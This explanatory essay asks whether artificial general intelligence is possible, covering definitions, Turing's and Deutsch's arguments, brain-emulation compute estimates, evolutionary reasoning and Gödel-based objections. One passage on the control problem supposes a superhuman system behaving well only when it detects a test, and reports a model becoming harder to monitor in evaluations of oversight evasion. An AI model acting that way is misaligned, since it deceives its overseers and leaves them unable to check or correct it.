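# Whether artificial general intelligence is possible, and what the answer means for superintelligence timelines

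## What is meant by AGI, superintelligence and "possible"

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means a machine that can do most or all cognitive tasks, such as reasoning, writing, planning and learning a new subject, at least as well as a human. The question of whether anyone could build such a machine is as old as the field of artificial intelligence. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, trace the field back to a 1955 conjecture that people could in principle describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. The answer matters for planning because a machine that matched people might lead to machines far more capable than people, and people would want to know how to control those machines before they existed.

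A machine of that later kind is a superintelligence, which is usually defined, after the philosopher Nick Bostrom, as one that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". A chess program does not qualify, however well it plays, because it is limited to one domain. In *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, Musser points out that breadth and level of ability are separate. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models (programs that learn to predict the next word of a text) were general but barely articulate. Superintelligence requires both breadth and a superhuman level, whereas AGI requires breadth and a level that Ben Goertzel, one of the researchers who popularised the term, described to Musser as "an arbitrary point".

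Surveys of experts often ask about human-level machine intelligence instead, and usually define it by jobs or tasks. Müller and Bostrom, who polled four groups of researchers in 2012 and 2013, thought "human-level" was too elusive and coined "high-level machine intelligence" for a machine that does most professions at least as well as "a typical human". One expert replied that they could not say what a typical human was. Müller and Bostrom later conceded that they perhaps should have specified whether "most" meant most kinds of profession or the professions most people work in. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) kept the phrase but set a much higher standard: unaided machines must do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, whether or not anyone chooses to use them. A machine that could replace typical workers in four out of five professions would meet the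 older definition but not the newer one, so the newer survey's dates are not updates of the older survey's.

### How the definition changes the answer

Definitions of AGI differ in what they measure. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) assesses cognitive abilities against those of a well-educated adult. It takes ten broad abilities from a theory of human cognition that psychologists built on a century of test results. Each ability carries 10% of the score, and only 100% is AGI. The definition excludes physical skills, and the paper describes its target as "human-level AI, not economy-level AI". OpenAI's charter defines AGI by paid work, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* defines AGI by learning, as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a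 human can.

The same machine can count as AGI under one definition and not under another. Suppose a machine does most paid jobs better than the people who hold them, without supervision, but needed millions of training examples for each job and stores nothing new in long-term memory once in service. It is AGI by OpenAI's definition. It falls short of Hendrycks and colleagues' definition, scoring at most 90%, because storing new memories is one of the ten abilities that make up the score. ARC Prize's definition also excludes it, because the machine would need another million examples to learn an unfamiliar task that a new employee can pick up in an afternoon.

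The memory gap in this example is realistic. When Hendrycks and colleagues scored GPT-5, a leading model of 2025, it reached 57% overall and zero on long-term memory storage. Conversely, a machine that could learn any skill as fast as a person, but had not yet been taught any, would meet ARC Prize's definition and fail the other two. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) sorts the many definitions partly by whether a machine can already do tasks or can learn to do them.

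People also disagree about whether real systems qualify. Fried (2026), in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, reported that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, personally believes the company has reached AGI, while ARC Prize declined to call the model AGI even though it scored 99.9% on ARC Prize's puzzle games in one setup. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, concludes from such disagreements that the main definitions measure different quantities, so further evidence about what machines can do will not by itself make the verdicts agree. That seems right, and it complicates the move from possibility to dates. Arguments about whether a computer could match the brain mostly concern cognitive abilities, while many forecasts concern jobs, and applying a conclusion about one to the other requires an extra step that people often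 leave out.

### "Human-level" and "general" are different targets

The word "general" causes further confusion. *Human ≠ AGI* (Yampolskiy, 2020) calls an agent general if it can learn anything that any other agent can learn. By that definition, humans are not general if some agent can learn a task that no human can. The paper's candidates for such tasks include some that narrow AI programs could already do in 2020, such as telling a person's age and smoking status from a retinal image, or recovering a password from the sound of typing.

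Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks whom Yampolskiy quotes at length, gives a more vivid example. About a million nerve fibres run from each eye to the brain. Suppose a surgeon cut one of these nerves in infancy and inserted a device that shuffled the fibres into a fixed random order. The brain would still receive all the information, but the wiring of the visual cortex is largely local and relies on neighbouring fibres carrying neighbouring points of the image. LeCun is therefore confident that the child would never learn to see as well as other children. A learning program that made no assumption about which inputs are neighbours would do equally well with either order.

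Nobody has run that experiment. Yampolskiy also suggests proving the point by showing that some task would take an average person more than 120 years to learn, but the paper does not include such a calculation. The conclusion is still hard to resist, because a single task out of all possible tasks is enough to establish it. Goldfeder and colleagues, including LeCun, use chess to argue for it. Magnus Carlsen may be the best human player in history, but ordinary chess programs beat him easily. They argue that people call Carlsen good at chess only because they compare him with other people.

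Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk have objected that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. In their view, the brain is general in the same way as a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer following a program. Given enough time, memory and data, they argue, a brain could learn anything computable. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that real people have finite memory, time and attention, and within those limits can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. Both claims can be true, and the dispute is over whether to take those limits into account. For example, a patient person with unlimited paper could beat Carlsen by working through a chess program by hand, but a single move might take longer than a lifetime.

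Some denials of AGI are much weaker than they sound as claims about feasibility. LeCun has said that there is no such thing as AGI, then immediately added, "There may be such a thing as human-level AI." Someone who holds that view does not dispute that a machine could match people at everything people do.

Under Yampolskiy's definition, AGI is equal in capability to superintelligence, and he infers that the step from one to the other must be abrupt. This inference follows from his definition and is not evidence about how fast a human-level machine would improve.

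"Human-level" is also vague. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) dismisses it as a sociological comparison because people differ so much in ability, schooling and access to tools. It is probably best to read the term as a minimum. Machines already calculate far better than people, so a machine that matched people at their strongest tasks would be well ahead of them at many others.

### Three senses of "possible"

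People say that something "cannot" happen for very different reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Varieties of Modality* (2012) lists examples, three of which are enough here.

- Nobody can be both married and a bachelor. The description contradicts itself, so the thing is logically impossible.
- Nothing can travel faster than light. There is no contradiction in the idea, but a law of nature forbids it. It is logically possible and physically impossible.
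- Nobody can get from London to New York in less than an hour. No law of nature stands in the way, and a satellite in low orbit covers that distance in under fifteen minutes, but no airline has a plane that fast. The trip is physically possible and, for now, impossible in practice.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemology of Modality* defines something as physically possible if it is logically consistent with the laws of physics. "Possible in principle" combines the logical and physical senses, and means that nothing in logic, mathematics or physics rules the thing out. "Possible in practice" means that people could achieve it with the time, data, computing power and knowledge they could obtain.

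Practical impossibility can be temporary or permanent, and the difference matters a good deal for AGI. The fast plane may be impossible only until engineers learn how to build it. A driver with sixty deliveries who tries to find the shortest round by measuring every possible order of stops faces a permanent impossibility. The method would work in principle, but there are more orders than atoms in the observable universe, and no future computer will get through them. Cleverer methods can handle sixty stops. Computer scientists call a problem intractable when every method of solving it involves similar growth in the work required as the problem gets larger.

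Objections to AGI concern different senses of "possible". A theorem that no program could reason as people do would show that AGI is impossible in principle. So would a proof that thinking depends on a physical process that no machine could reproduce. If only today's computers were unable to reproduce it, other kinds of machine might still be able to. An argument that the necessary learning is intractable would mean that AGI is possible in principle but still out of reach. An argument that present methods fall short shows only that AGI is not yet possible in practice.

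"Possible" can also describe only the speaker's knowledge. A detective who says Fred could be the killer means only that the evidence hasn't ruled Fred out. Similarly, "AGI may be possible" often means that the speaker knows of no proof against it, which is a much weaker claim than that the laws of physics permit it.

### The control problem and the chain of questions

The control problem is how to keep a system more capable than people acting as people intend. OpenAI's *built for broad benefit* says that powerful systems must remain safe, aligned with human intent and subject to human control. People usually control a machine by checking its work and stopping it when it goes wrong, which requires understanding what it is doing. A system that outperformed them at programming, planning and persuasion could produce work they couldn't check, or could behave well only when it detected a test.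 Weaker systems already give some sense of the problem. Fried reports that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor in evaluations of whether it could evade oversight, and that the company called the decline serious.

How urgent the control problem is depends on a chain of questions:

1. Can people build AGI at all?
2. If they can, when will they?
3. How soon after that would superintelligence follow?
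4. How early must people start work on control to finish it in time?

Müller and Bostrom's questionnaire had much the same structure. They first asked for the year by which human-level machines would exist, with a box for "never". They then told respondents to assume that such machines would exist, because the next question makes no sense otherwise, and asked how soon other machines would surpass every human in most professions.

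If people can never build AGI, the other three questions no longer arise. There is no arrival date to estimate and no system to prepare for. Superintelligence is also impossible, because anything that greatly exceeds humans in virtually all domains already meets the definition of AGI. These conclusions require an argument that logic, physics or permanent intractability rules AGI out. An argument that present methods can't produce it bears only on the date. The argument must also apply to machines that match people, and LeCun's denial that anything is fully general does not. Even if AGI is impossible, some dangers remain. Yampolskiy notes that an AI can be dangerous without being general, if it is superior to humans in a few strategic domains.

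A "yes" settles much less. It is compatible with AGI arriving next year or in two centuries, a figure some sceptics have given. It also leaves open whether machines would stall near the human level for generations or pass it within months, and whether reliable methods of control would take two years to develop or forty. Birds showed that heavier-than-air flight was physically possible, but nobody could have worked out from them that people would manage it in 1903, how soon aircraft would fly faster than every bird, or how long engineers would need to make flying safe.

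## Why many think a computer could match the brain

Birds showed that flight was possible, and the brain shows in the same way that a physical object weighing less than two kilograms can do everything people do by thinking. This does not prove that a computer could do the same, because computers carry out a program one step after another and a brain does not appear to work that way. To conclude that a computer could match the brain, most people who think AGI is possible rely on an argument that goes back to the mathematician Alan Turing.

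### Turing's universal machine

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) replaced the question of whether machines can think with a question about a game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, and tries to tell which is which. Turing asked whether one could imagine a digital computer that would do well at this game, even if no existing computer would.

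His case relies on a property of digital computers called universality. Suppose a wheel with three positions clicks round one place every second unless someone holds a lever. A table with six entries describes it completely by giving the next position for each combination of current position and lever setting. A computer that stores the table can work out everything the wheel will do. The same method works for any machine that jumps between a finite number of distinct states, as long as the computer has enough storage and speed. So if any machine of this sort could play the game well, an ordinary computer with the right program could too.

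The material makes no difference either. Charles Babbage's Analytical Engine, a nineteenth-century design that he never finished, would have used mechanical wheels, but with enough storage and time it could have run any program that an electronic computer can.

Turing acknowledged that the brain is not a machine of this sort. Nerve impulses vary continuously, and a small difference in the size of one may make a large difference to what the next cell does. He replied that the computer does not need to copy the brain exactly. A differential analyser, a calculating machine with continuously moving parts, gives a slightly inaccurate value for π, and no digital computer could predict exactly which value. But a computer that answered 3.14 about half the time, and usually 3.13 or 3.15 otherwise, would be very hard to tell apart from the analyser.

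That answers an objection but doesn't show that a computer could do what a brain does. Turing acknowledged that he had "no very convincing arguments of a positive nature". He thought the only satisfactory support would come from waiting until the end of the century and trying the experiment.

### The Church–Turing thesis

People often try to complete the case with the Church–Turing thesis, which Turing and the logician Alonzo Church proposed independently in the 1930s. At that time, a "computer" was a person who did calculations for a living. The thesis holds that a Turing machine could calculate anything such a clerk could work out by following a finite list of exact instructions, with a pencil, unlimited paper and no ingenuity.

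Hardly anyone doubts this, but it isn't a theorem in the ordinary sense, because "calculating without ingenuity" is an informal idea. Turing listed what he took to be the essential features of the clerk's work, such as taking in only a limited number of symbols at a glance, and showed that a machine could do any work with those features. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997) notes that nobody has shown with mathematical certainty that the list is correct. Much of the evidence is that logicians tried to make the idea precise in several very different ways and all arrived at the same set of calculations.

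Even if true, the Church-Turing thesis covers only the calculations a human clerk could do by following set steps, such as adding up a column of figures, and not the activity of the clerk's brain cells. The philosopher John Searle once cited it as showing that a computer could simulate the brain, given a precise enough description of the brain's operations as a set of steps. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that the arguments Church and Turing gave for their thesis do not support claims about simulating physical systems.

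Logic alone does not rule out machines that can compute more than a Turing machine. For example, there is no contradiction in a machine that takes one second for its first step, half a second for the next, a quarter of a second for the one after that, and so on. It would complete infinitely many steps within two seconds, and could then answer questions that no Turing machine can answer in general, such as whether a given program will ever stop. Whether anything in nature, including the brain, has such powers is a question for physics.

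### Deutsch's physical version

The physicist David Deutsch conjectured, as a principle of physics, that a universal computer could perfectly simulate every finite physical system, including any object on which people could experiment (*Quantum theory, the Church-Turing principle and the universal quantum computer*, 1985).

For a computer to simulate a physical system perfectly, every experiment on the system must have an equivalent on the computer that gives each possible result with the same probability, so that nobody could tell the two apart from outside. A Turing machine cannot do this for the objects of classical physics. A ball can be at any point along a continuous line, but a Turing machine's possible finite inputs can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, so there are too few of them to describe every point.

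Deutsch therefore designed a universal quantum computer on paper and argued that it could perfectly simulate any system with a finite-dimensional state space (roughly, a limited number of distinguishable states). The theory of black holes suggests that everything within a bounded region has such a state space. But Deutsch left open whether the principle holds throughout nature, because physicists did not understand the universe's states and dynamics well enough. He regarded it as an empirical claim, like the conservation of energy.

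None of this implies that AGI would need a quantum computer. Deutsch's machine computes the same functions of whole numbers as a Turing machine, although it does some tasks faster. An ordinary computer can calculate the probabilities of a quantum system's outcomes by multiplying large tables of numbers, though often too slowly to be practical.

That suggests a more modest principle, that a Turing machine could simulate every finite physical system to any desired accuracy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats this as an open question too. In 1981 the mathematicians Marian Pour-El and Ian Richards showed that a wave obeying a standard equation of physics could violate the principle, even if it started from conditions a computer could calculate. Nobody knows whether those starting conditions can occur in nature.

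### The argument from simulation

With a physical principle of this kind, the case for a computer matching the brain becomes a short argument:

1. The brain is a finite physical system.
2. A computer with enough time and memory could simulate any finite physical system closely enough to reproduce its behaviour.
3. So a computer with enough time and memory could do what a brain does.

The conclusion follows if both premises are true. No one can prove the first, that the brain is a finite physical system, but biology strongly supports it, and anyone who denies it has to hold that something non-physical does part of the thinking. The second, that a computer could simulate any such system, is a conjecture that fits what physicists know but could still be false.

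The conjecture is also stronger than the argument requires. If some exotic material behaved in a way that no program could reproduce, this would matter for AGI only if the brain used the same behaviour, as the physicist Roger Penrose has proposed. The simulation also does not have to be perfect. It only has to behave as the person being simulated might well have behaved. Turing remarked that moving one electron by a billionth of a centimetre might decide whether an avalanche kills a man a year later. If the brain is that sensitive to small changes, no simulation could predict what a particular doctor will say to a patient next Tuesday. But the doctor would also have said something slightly different after a worse night's sleep, and would still have been competent.

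The products of a brain that matter for AGI are answers, plans and decisions, and a simulation can produce real ones. A simulated calculation of seven times eight, for example, gives a real 56. The familiar objection that a simulated storm makes nobody wet therefore doesn't apply to these products. Whether a simulated brain would be conscious, or would really understand anything, is a separate question that definitions of AGI based on task performance leave open.

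The argument also doesn't identify the program. A suitable program could exist without anyone ever finding it. In *Why machines will still not rule the world*, Landgrebe and Smith (2026) attack the argument on this point, claiming that nobody can obtain the necessary equations and starting conditions.

### What neural networks can represent

A different theoretical argument makes no assumptions about physics. It concerns artificial neural networks, the kind of program behind modern AI. A simple network takes a list of numbers x, feeds it to a layer of k units and combines their outputs:

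g(x) = C·σ(Ax + b)

Each unit multiplies the inputs by its own weights (a row of A), adds a constant (from b) and passes the total through a fixed curve σ. The weights in C determine how much each unit contributes to the result. George Cybenko, and separately Kurt Hornik, Maxwell Stinchcombe and Halbert White, proved that networks with one such layer are universal approximators, meaning that for any continuous function f on a closed and bounded region, and any margin of error ε, however small, some network of this form stays within ε of f everywhere in the region. In the general version that Landgrebe and Smith give, σ can be any continuous curve that isn't a polynomial.

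A day's temperature curve shows why this works. If σ is a steep step from 0 to 1, one unit can step up at nine o'clock and another at ten, and subtracting the second from the first leaves a block one hour wide. Twenty-four of these blocks, scaled to suitable heights, follow the curve roughly, and 1,440 one-minute blocks follow it closely.

If intelligent behaviour is a function from what a person has seen and heard to what the person does next, then a large enough network could represent a good approximation to it. Unlike Deutsch's principle, this claim rests on a theorem. But the theorem gives only limited support to the idea that a computer could match the brain, because ordinary polynomials can also approximate any continuous function on a closed and bounded region. Karl Weierstrass proved this for functions of one variable in 1885, and nobody took it as evidence that polynomials could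 be intelligent.

The theorem guarantees that good weights exist but, as Landgrebe and Smith point out, leaves open whether training on finite data would ever find them. Engineers train a network by adjusting its weights little by little to reduce its errors on a set of examples. A network can fit those examples perfectly and still be wrong about what happens between them. For instance, weather readings taken at noon and midnight are consistent with either a steady afternoon or a sudden storm at four o'clock, so a network that fits both readings may still get the afternoon wrong.

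Size could also be a problem. With a hundred inputs instead of one, each divided into only ten intervals, building with blocks would take 10¹⁰⁰ blocks. Practical networks have to exploit regularities in their task to avoid needing so many blocks, and the theorem gives no reason to expect that human cognition has enough of these regularities.

### Copying a brain

In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) turns the argument from simulation into a prediction. He defines emulation as simulating the brain's internal processes in enough detail to reproduce its approximate patterns of behaviour. His argument has three premises: the brain is a machine, people will be able to emulate it within centuries, and an emulation would be at least as intelligent as an average human. He concludes that AI at this level will exist within that time, unless something such as a nuclear war or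 a deliberate ban prevents it.

Chalmers extends the case beyond computers. He argues that if the brain relies on quantum processes that no program can reproduce, engineers could build an artificial system that uses the same processes, though it might not be a computer. To those who deny that an emulation would have a mind, he replies that he measures intelligence by behaviour alone, because machines with apparently superintelligent outputs would transform the world whether or not they were conscious. The main remaining objection is that non-mechanical processes contribute to the brain's work and that no emulation could capture them.

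The weaker premise is that people will acquire the ability to emulate a brain. Chalmers supports it partly by claiming that computers can simulate microscopic physical processes as closely as anyone likes. This repeats the conjecture about physics and has no bearing on whether people could collect the necessary data about a real brain. He also argues that scientists keep improving their understanding of biological machines and have met no obvious limit. This is a reasonable extrapolation, but the premise depends mostly on it.

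Turing had already described how hard it can be to work out a program from its outputs. He had written a small program for the Manchester computer, using only 1,000 units of storage, that answered any sixteen-digit number with another within two seconds. He defied anyone to learn enough from its answers to predict its reply to a number they had not tried, and suggested a thousand years as a reasonable time limit. At one question every two seconds, that allows about 16 billion questions, which would cover fewer than one in 600,000 of the 10¹⁶ possible sixteen-digit strings.

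Later writers named this Turing's Wager and applied it to the brain, arguing that if a thousand years of observation would not reveal a program that small, nobody could expect to infer the brain's far larger program by watching what people do. Turing himself used the example to answer critics who thought people could not be machines because no complete set of rules governs their behaviour. It showed that failing to find the rules is poor evidence that there are none.

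The Wager is a serious obstacle to emulating a brain from behaviour alone, but a less serious one for someone who can look inside. An engineer with access to the Manchester computer's store could have copied the program, and brain emulation would likewise depend on recording cells and their connections directly. People disagree about whether scanning could ever capture enough detail, and a wiring diagram would still not show how each connection alters the signals that pass through it. The Wager also does not apply to machines that reach human ability in other ways, since a machine can solve the problems people solve without copying anyone's program.

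### How much computing power a brain represents

If somebody did have the data, the computing power needed to run the emulation would depend mainly on how much detail it had to include. *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) lists how many arithmetical operations per second different kinds of model need to simulate one neuron in real time, and puts the number of neurons in a human brain at just under 10¹¹. Multiplying the two gives a rough estimate for the whole brain.

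| What the model includes | Operations per second, one neuron | Operations per second, whole brain |
|---|---|---|
| Groups of neurons, in outline | 1 to 10 | 10¹¹ to 10¹² |
| Each neuron, in very simple form | 1,000 | 10¹⁴ |
| Realistic electrical behaviour of each neuron | 1.2 million | about 10¹⁷ |
| Separate compartments within each neuron | about 10⁹ to 10¹⁰ | about 10²⁰ to 10²¹ |

When Shulman and Bostrom wrote, the most powerful supercomputer was Japan's K computer, which performed 10¹⁶ operations per second. By these figures, it already had a hundred times the power needed to run the very simple neurons, and could have run the electrically realistic ones at about a twelfth of natural speed. Shulman and Bostrom report that ordinary computers had been getting ten times as powerful about every 6.7 years. If the largest machines kept up that pace from 2012 to 2026, they would now perform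 about 10¹⁸ operations per second. This would be enough to run electrically realistic neurons in real time, but the most detailed models would need a hundred to a thousand times more.

The estimates span ten orders of magnitude because nobody knows how much of a neuron's activity matters for thinking. They also leave out the work of moving data between processors. But a machine might match human abilities with much less computing power than it would take to simulate a brain. For example, a pocket calculator multiplies two numbers with a few circuits, while a person uses a large part of the brain. So if a model with a given level of detail would reproduce a brain's abilities, the computing power it needs is best read as an upper limit on what AGI requires.

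Turing made a similar estimate when computers had very little memory. Figures for the brain's storage capacity ranged from 10¹⁰ to 10¹⁵ binary digits, and he favoured the lower values. He thought 10⁹ would be enough for the imitation game, half his figure for the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*. He saw the problem as mainly one of programming, and calculated that sixty people working at his own rate of a thousand digits a day might finish the program in fifty years if none of their work had to be discarded.

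### The argument from evolution

Turing hoped programmers could save time by writing a child's mind and teaching it, instead of writing an adult mind. Borrowing from evolution, they would try out different designs, with changes to the program serving as mutations and the experimenter's judgement as natural selection. He expected this to be faster than evolution, because an experimenter who finds the cause of a weakness can probably think of a change that would fix it.

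Chalmers draws a more general conclusion from evolution. In the version of his argument that Shulman and Bostrom quote, evolution produced human intelligence mechanically and without miracles, so people can probably produce human-level AI before long. This could mean that engineers would find their own solution to a problem that blind trial and error solved, or that they would rerun evolution inside a computer.

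Rerunning evolution would take an enormous amount of computation. Shulman and Bostrom start from the world's 10¹⁹ insects, allow each as many neurons as a fruit fly, and add a margin for other animals to reach 10²⁵ neurons alive at any time. They estimate that simulating these neurons over a billion years of evolution, within one year, would take between 10³¹ and 10⁴⁴ operations per second. (The least demanding neuron model they list actually gives about 10³⁴, which raises the low end.) If computing speed grew tenfold every 6.7 years, starting from the K computer, it would reach only about 10³¹ operations per second after a century.

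Engineers could avoid much of evolution's waste. Natural selection was not directed toward intelligence, and much of it went into things like the contest between immune systems and parasites. But Shulman and Bostrom cannot say whether avoiding this waste would reduce the computation needed by 5, 10 or 25 powers of ten, and that difference determines whether the method is practical.

If engineers instead found their own solution, they would not need the computing power to repeat evolution. The argument would then depend on evolution's success being a sign that the problem is fairly easy, and Shulman and Bostrom raise a difficulty with that inference. Suppose intelligence is so hard to evolve that it appears on only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ planets with life. Observers on that planet would still find that evolution had produced them, just as observers would on a planet where intelligence evolves easily.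 The fact that intelligence evolved on Earth is therefore, taken alone, weak evidence about how difficult it was to evolve.

How weak the evidence is depends on an unsettled question about how people should reason from their own existence. Suppose two theories about a universe with a million life-bearing planets are equally likely. In one, intelligence evolves on all of them, and in the other, on exactly one. Under the self-sampling assumption, people should reason as if they were picked at random from the observers who actually exist. They are certain to find themselves on a planet where intelligence evolved under either theory, so the odds stay even. Under the self-indication assumption, people should reason as if they were picked at random from all the observers who might have existed. The theory with a million civilisations then becomes a million times as likely as the other, if each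 civilisation has the same population. This strongly favours the view that intelligence evolves easily, but it relies on almost no biological evidence, which many people find suspicious.

Those who reject the self-indication assumption can still use the details of evolution to judge how hard intelligence is to evolve. Human observers had to have intelligent ancestors, but they did not need crows or octopuses to become good at solving problems. Abilities that evolved separately in distant branches of life are therefore better evidence than human intelligence that such abilities evolve easily. After reviewing such evidence and the timing of evolutionary events, Shulman and Bostrom conclude that the data rule out many specific theories on which intelligence is extremely hard to evolve, but not the general possibility that it is. They still think the evolutionary argument should make people somewhat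 more confident that human-level AI is feasible.

### Possible in principle, without a date

The selection effect weakens the argument that intelligence should be easy to engineer because evolution produced it. Machine intelligence could still be possible in principle, because even a brain that arose by an extraordinary fluke is a working example. If the brain is wholly physical, then the laws of physics allow an arrangement of matter with human intelligence, and it would be surprising if they allowed it only in biological brains. An ordinary computer could probably be such an arrangement, but this is less certain because it depends on the unproved claim that a program can reproduce whatever the brain does.

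Chalmers's arguments about emulation and evolution do not establish when human-level AI will arrive. He stipulated that "before long" would mean within centuries. In 2010, he thought that human-level AI within three decades would be surprising, but that it was more likely than not to arrive before 2100. Someone who accepted both arguments could reasonably have given quite different estimates.

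## Objections from Gödel's theorem, understanding and quantum physics

The argument from simulation assumes that a program could reproduce whatever the brain does. The best-known attempt to refute it relies on a theorem about arithmetic that the logician Kurt Gödel published in 1931. If the attempt succeeded, a human mind could do something that no program could, however fast the computer.

### Gödel's theorem

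A formal system consists of starting assumptions, called axioms, and rules for deriving statements from them, all precise enough for a computer to check every step of a proof. It is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its opposite. Gödel's first incompleteness theorem is that for any consistent formal system capable of basic arithmetic, there is a true statement of arithmetic that the system cannot prove.

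Gödel gave every formula and every proof a number, which turned claims about proofs into claims about numbers. For any such system F, he could then write an arithmetical sentence G that amounts to "F does not prove G". If F proved G, it could also check that proof and derive the negation of G, which would make F inconsistent. So if F is consistent, it does not prove G, and G is therefore true.

Feferman's *Penrose's Gödelian argument* gives a version about computer programs that takes only a few lines to prove. Suppose we number all the programs that take a single number as input. Suppose also that a checking program, A, takes a program's number and an input, and stops only if that program would run for ever on that input. Giving A the same number twice is a computation on a single number, so it is already on the list, say as program k. Running program k on the number k is then the same as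 running A on (k, k). If this computation stopped, program k would have to run for ever on k, which is a contradiction. So it never stops, and A never reports this fact. Anyone who trusts A can follow the reasoning and learn something that A cannot establish.

### The argument that minds are not machines

Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, used the theorem to argue that no machine could be an adequate model of a mind:

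1. A machine that follows definite rules corresponds to a formal system. Its built-in assumptions are the axioms, and the statements it can produce as true are the theorems.
2. If the system is consistent and includes basic arithmetic, it has a Gödel sentence that the machine cannot produce as true.
3. A person can follow Gödel's reasoning and see that the sentence is true.
4. So the person can do something that the machine cannot, and this holds for every machine.

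An engineer could add the missing sentence to the machine's axioms, but the enlarged machine would have a new Gödel sentence. Even a machine with a rule for adding such sentences endlessly would have another it could not prove. Turing had objected that a person who outdoes one machine in this way has not outdone all the others. Lucas replied that anyone who thinks the mind is a machine must say which machine, and that whichever one they choose will be unable to prove its own Gödel sentence.

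The failure would matter little in practice. Lucas called the question the machine can't answer "rather niggling, even trivial", and expected machines to outdo people at many other things. A machine with only this weakness could write software, run a company and learn Portuguese, and it would be AGI under any definition that requires the ability to do most cognitive tasks.

According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem*, the argument, if correct, rules out a machine with the same cognitive abilities as humans. But Lucas allowed that a sufficiently complicated artefact might stop being predictable from its parts and answer the Gödel question correctly. Although he would have said its builders had created a mind rather than a machine, they would still have to control it.

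### Knowing that one is consistent

Most critics reject the third step. Gödel's reasoning shows that G is true if F is consistent, and a machine can prove this conditional as well as a person can. To outdo the machine, the person must also know that F is consistent. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem shows that F cannot prove its own consistency if it is consistent.

In this argument, F has to capture all of a person's mathematical reasoning. Chalmers (1995), in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics*, points out that such a system could be as complex as the brain, and that there is no reason to think people could tell whether it was consistent, even if they have good reasons to trust a textbook system of arithmetic. Suppose a mathematician received a billion lines of code copied from her own brain. She could say that if the code never contradicts itself, its Gödel sentence is true, but the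 code could output the same statement.

Lucas answered that a mind can assert its own consistency on informal grounds, without a proof. A mind can do this, but the claim that people outdo every machine then depends on an informal judgement that might be wrong.

People also make mistakes, and the philosopher Hilary Putnam suggested to Lucas that they are inconsistent machines. An inconsistent formal system proves every statement, so it has no Gödel sentence that it cannot prove. Lucas replied that people do not assert everything. They give something up when they notice a contradiction, so he considered them fallible rather than inconsistent. He argued that a fallible machine that corrected itself would still have a Gödel sentence.

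That reply applies the theorem too broadly, because the theorem covers only systems that never withdraw what they have proved. A program could instead judge whether a computation runs for ever by answering "yes", running the computation, and changing its answer to "no" if the computation stops. Every answer it settles on is correct, including the answer about the computation that A failed on, but it can never report that a "yes" is final. People who revise their opinions may be in much the same position.

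### Penrose's versions

Roger Penrose developed the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). A procedure is sound if it never yields a falsehood. Penrose's basic conclusion is that mathematicians do not find truths by a procedure they could know to be sound. Chalmers accepts this conclusion, which leaves open the possibility that mathematicians use a sound procedure but cannot know that it is sound.

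Penrose (1996), replying to nine critics, called this possibility far-fetched because the procedure would have to handle mathematics beyond the standard axioms of set theory, which did not help our remote ancestors survive. He thought it more plausible that evolution had favoured a general ability to understand, and that this ability was not computational. But a general ability to learn and reason could also be computational, and advanced mathematics could be a by-product of it, as reading is.

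Penrose also argued that engineers who built a mathematically able robot would know the methods they had used, even if the finished robot was too complicated to understand. He claimed that those methods would be enough to construct the formal system that the robot represents. But knowing how a system was made does not establish that it is sound. Engineers who train a language model know the training procedure but cannot certify that the model will never state a falsehood.

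*Shadows of the Mind* contains another argument, which Chalmers considered much better. Suppose a mathematician assumes that F captures all her reasoning. She trusts her reasoning, so she concludes that F is sound. She also concludes that F′, which is F plus her assumption, is sound, and therefore that the Gödel sentence of F′ is true. But she has reached this conclusion using only what F′ contains, and F′ cannot prove its own Gödel sentence. The contradiction seems to show that F does not capture all her reasoning, whatever F is.

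Chalmers found that a similar contradiction arises without any mention of machines. Suppose the mathematician is certain that she is consistent, and let S be a sentence equivalent to "I do not believe S". She reasons that if she believed S, she would believe both that she believes it and that she does not. She is certain she is consistent, so she concludes that she does not believe S. But S is equivalent to that conclusion, so she now believes S, which is a contradiction. Chalmers therefore attributes the contradiction to her certainty about her own soundness, not to the assumption that she is a formal system.

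Penrose replied that the contradiction disappears if the mathematician's certainty extends only to claims that a particular program never stops. Penrose's own argument needs only claims of this kind, and S is not one of them. He seems to be right that a reasoner restricted in this way could trust itself without paradox, but it is much less clear that human mathematicians are entitled to trust themselves completely. For example, the logician Gottlob Frege built a formal set theory that turned out to be inconsistent. Penrose counts this as a correctable error and says that his argument concerns what mathematical understanding could achieve in principle, with the errors removed.

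Penrose wants a conclusion about real brains, but an ideal mathematician who never errs is not a physical object. He considered that real mathematicians might be computational even if the ideal one is not, and objected that it would then be hard to explain how they come close to the ideal. The program that changes its answers shows how they could. No program can list exactly the computations that run for ever, but on any fixed set of questions this one makes fewer and fewer errors the longer it runs.

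Gödel himself drew a weaker conclusion. In a 1951 lecture that Feferman quotes, he said that either the human mind infinitely surpasses any finite machine, or some problems about whole-number equations are absolutely unsolvable. The second option is no obstacle to AGI, because a machine that could not solve those problems either would still match people. Feferman's verdict on Penrose's argument carries extra weight because he finds computational models of the mind extremely implausible, yet says the argument does nothing to strengthen that view.

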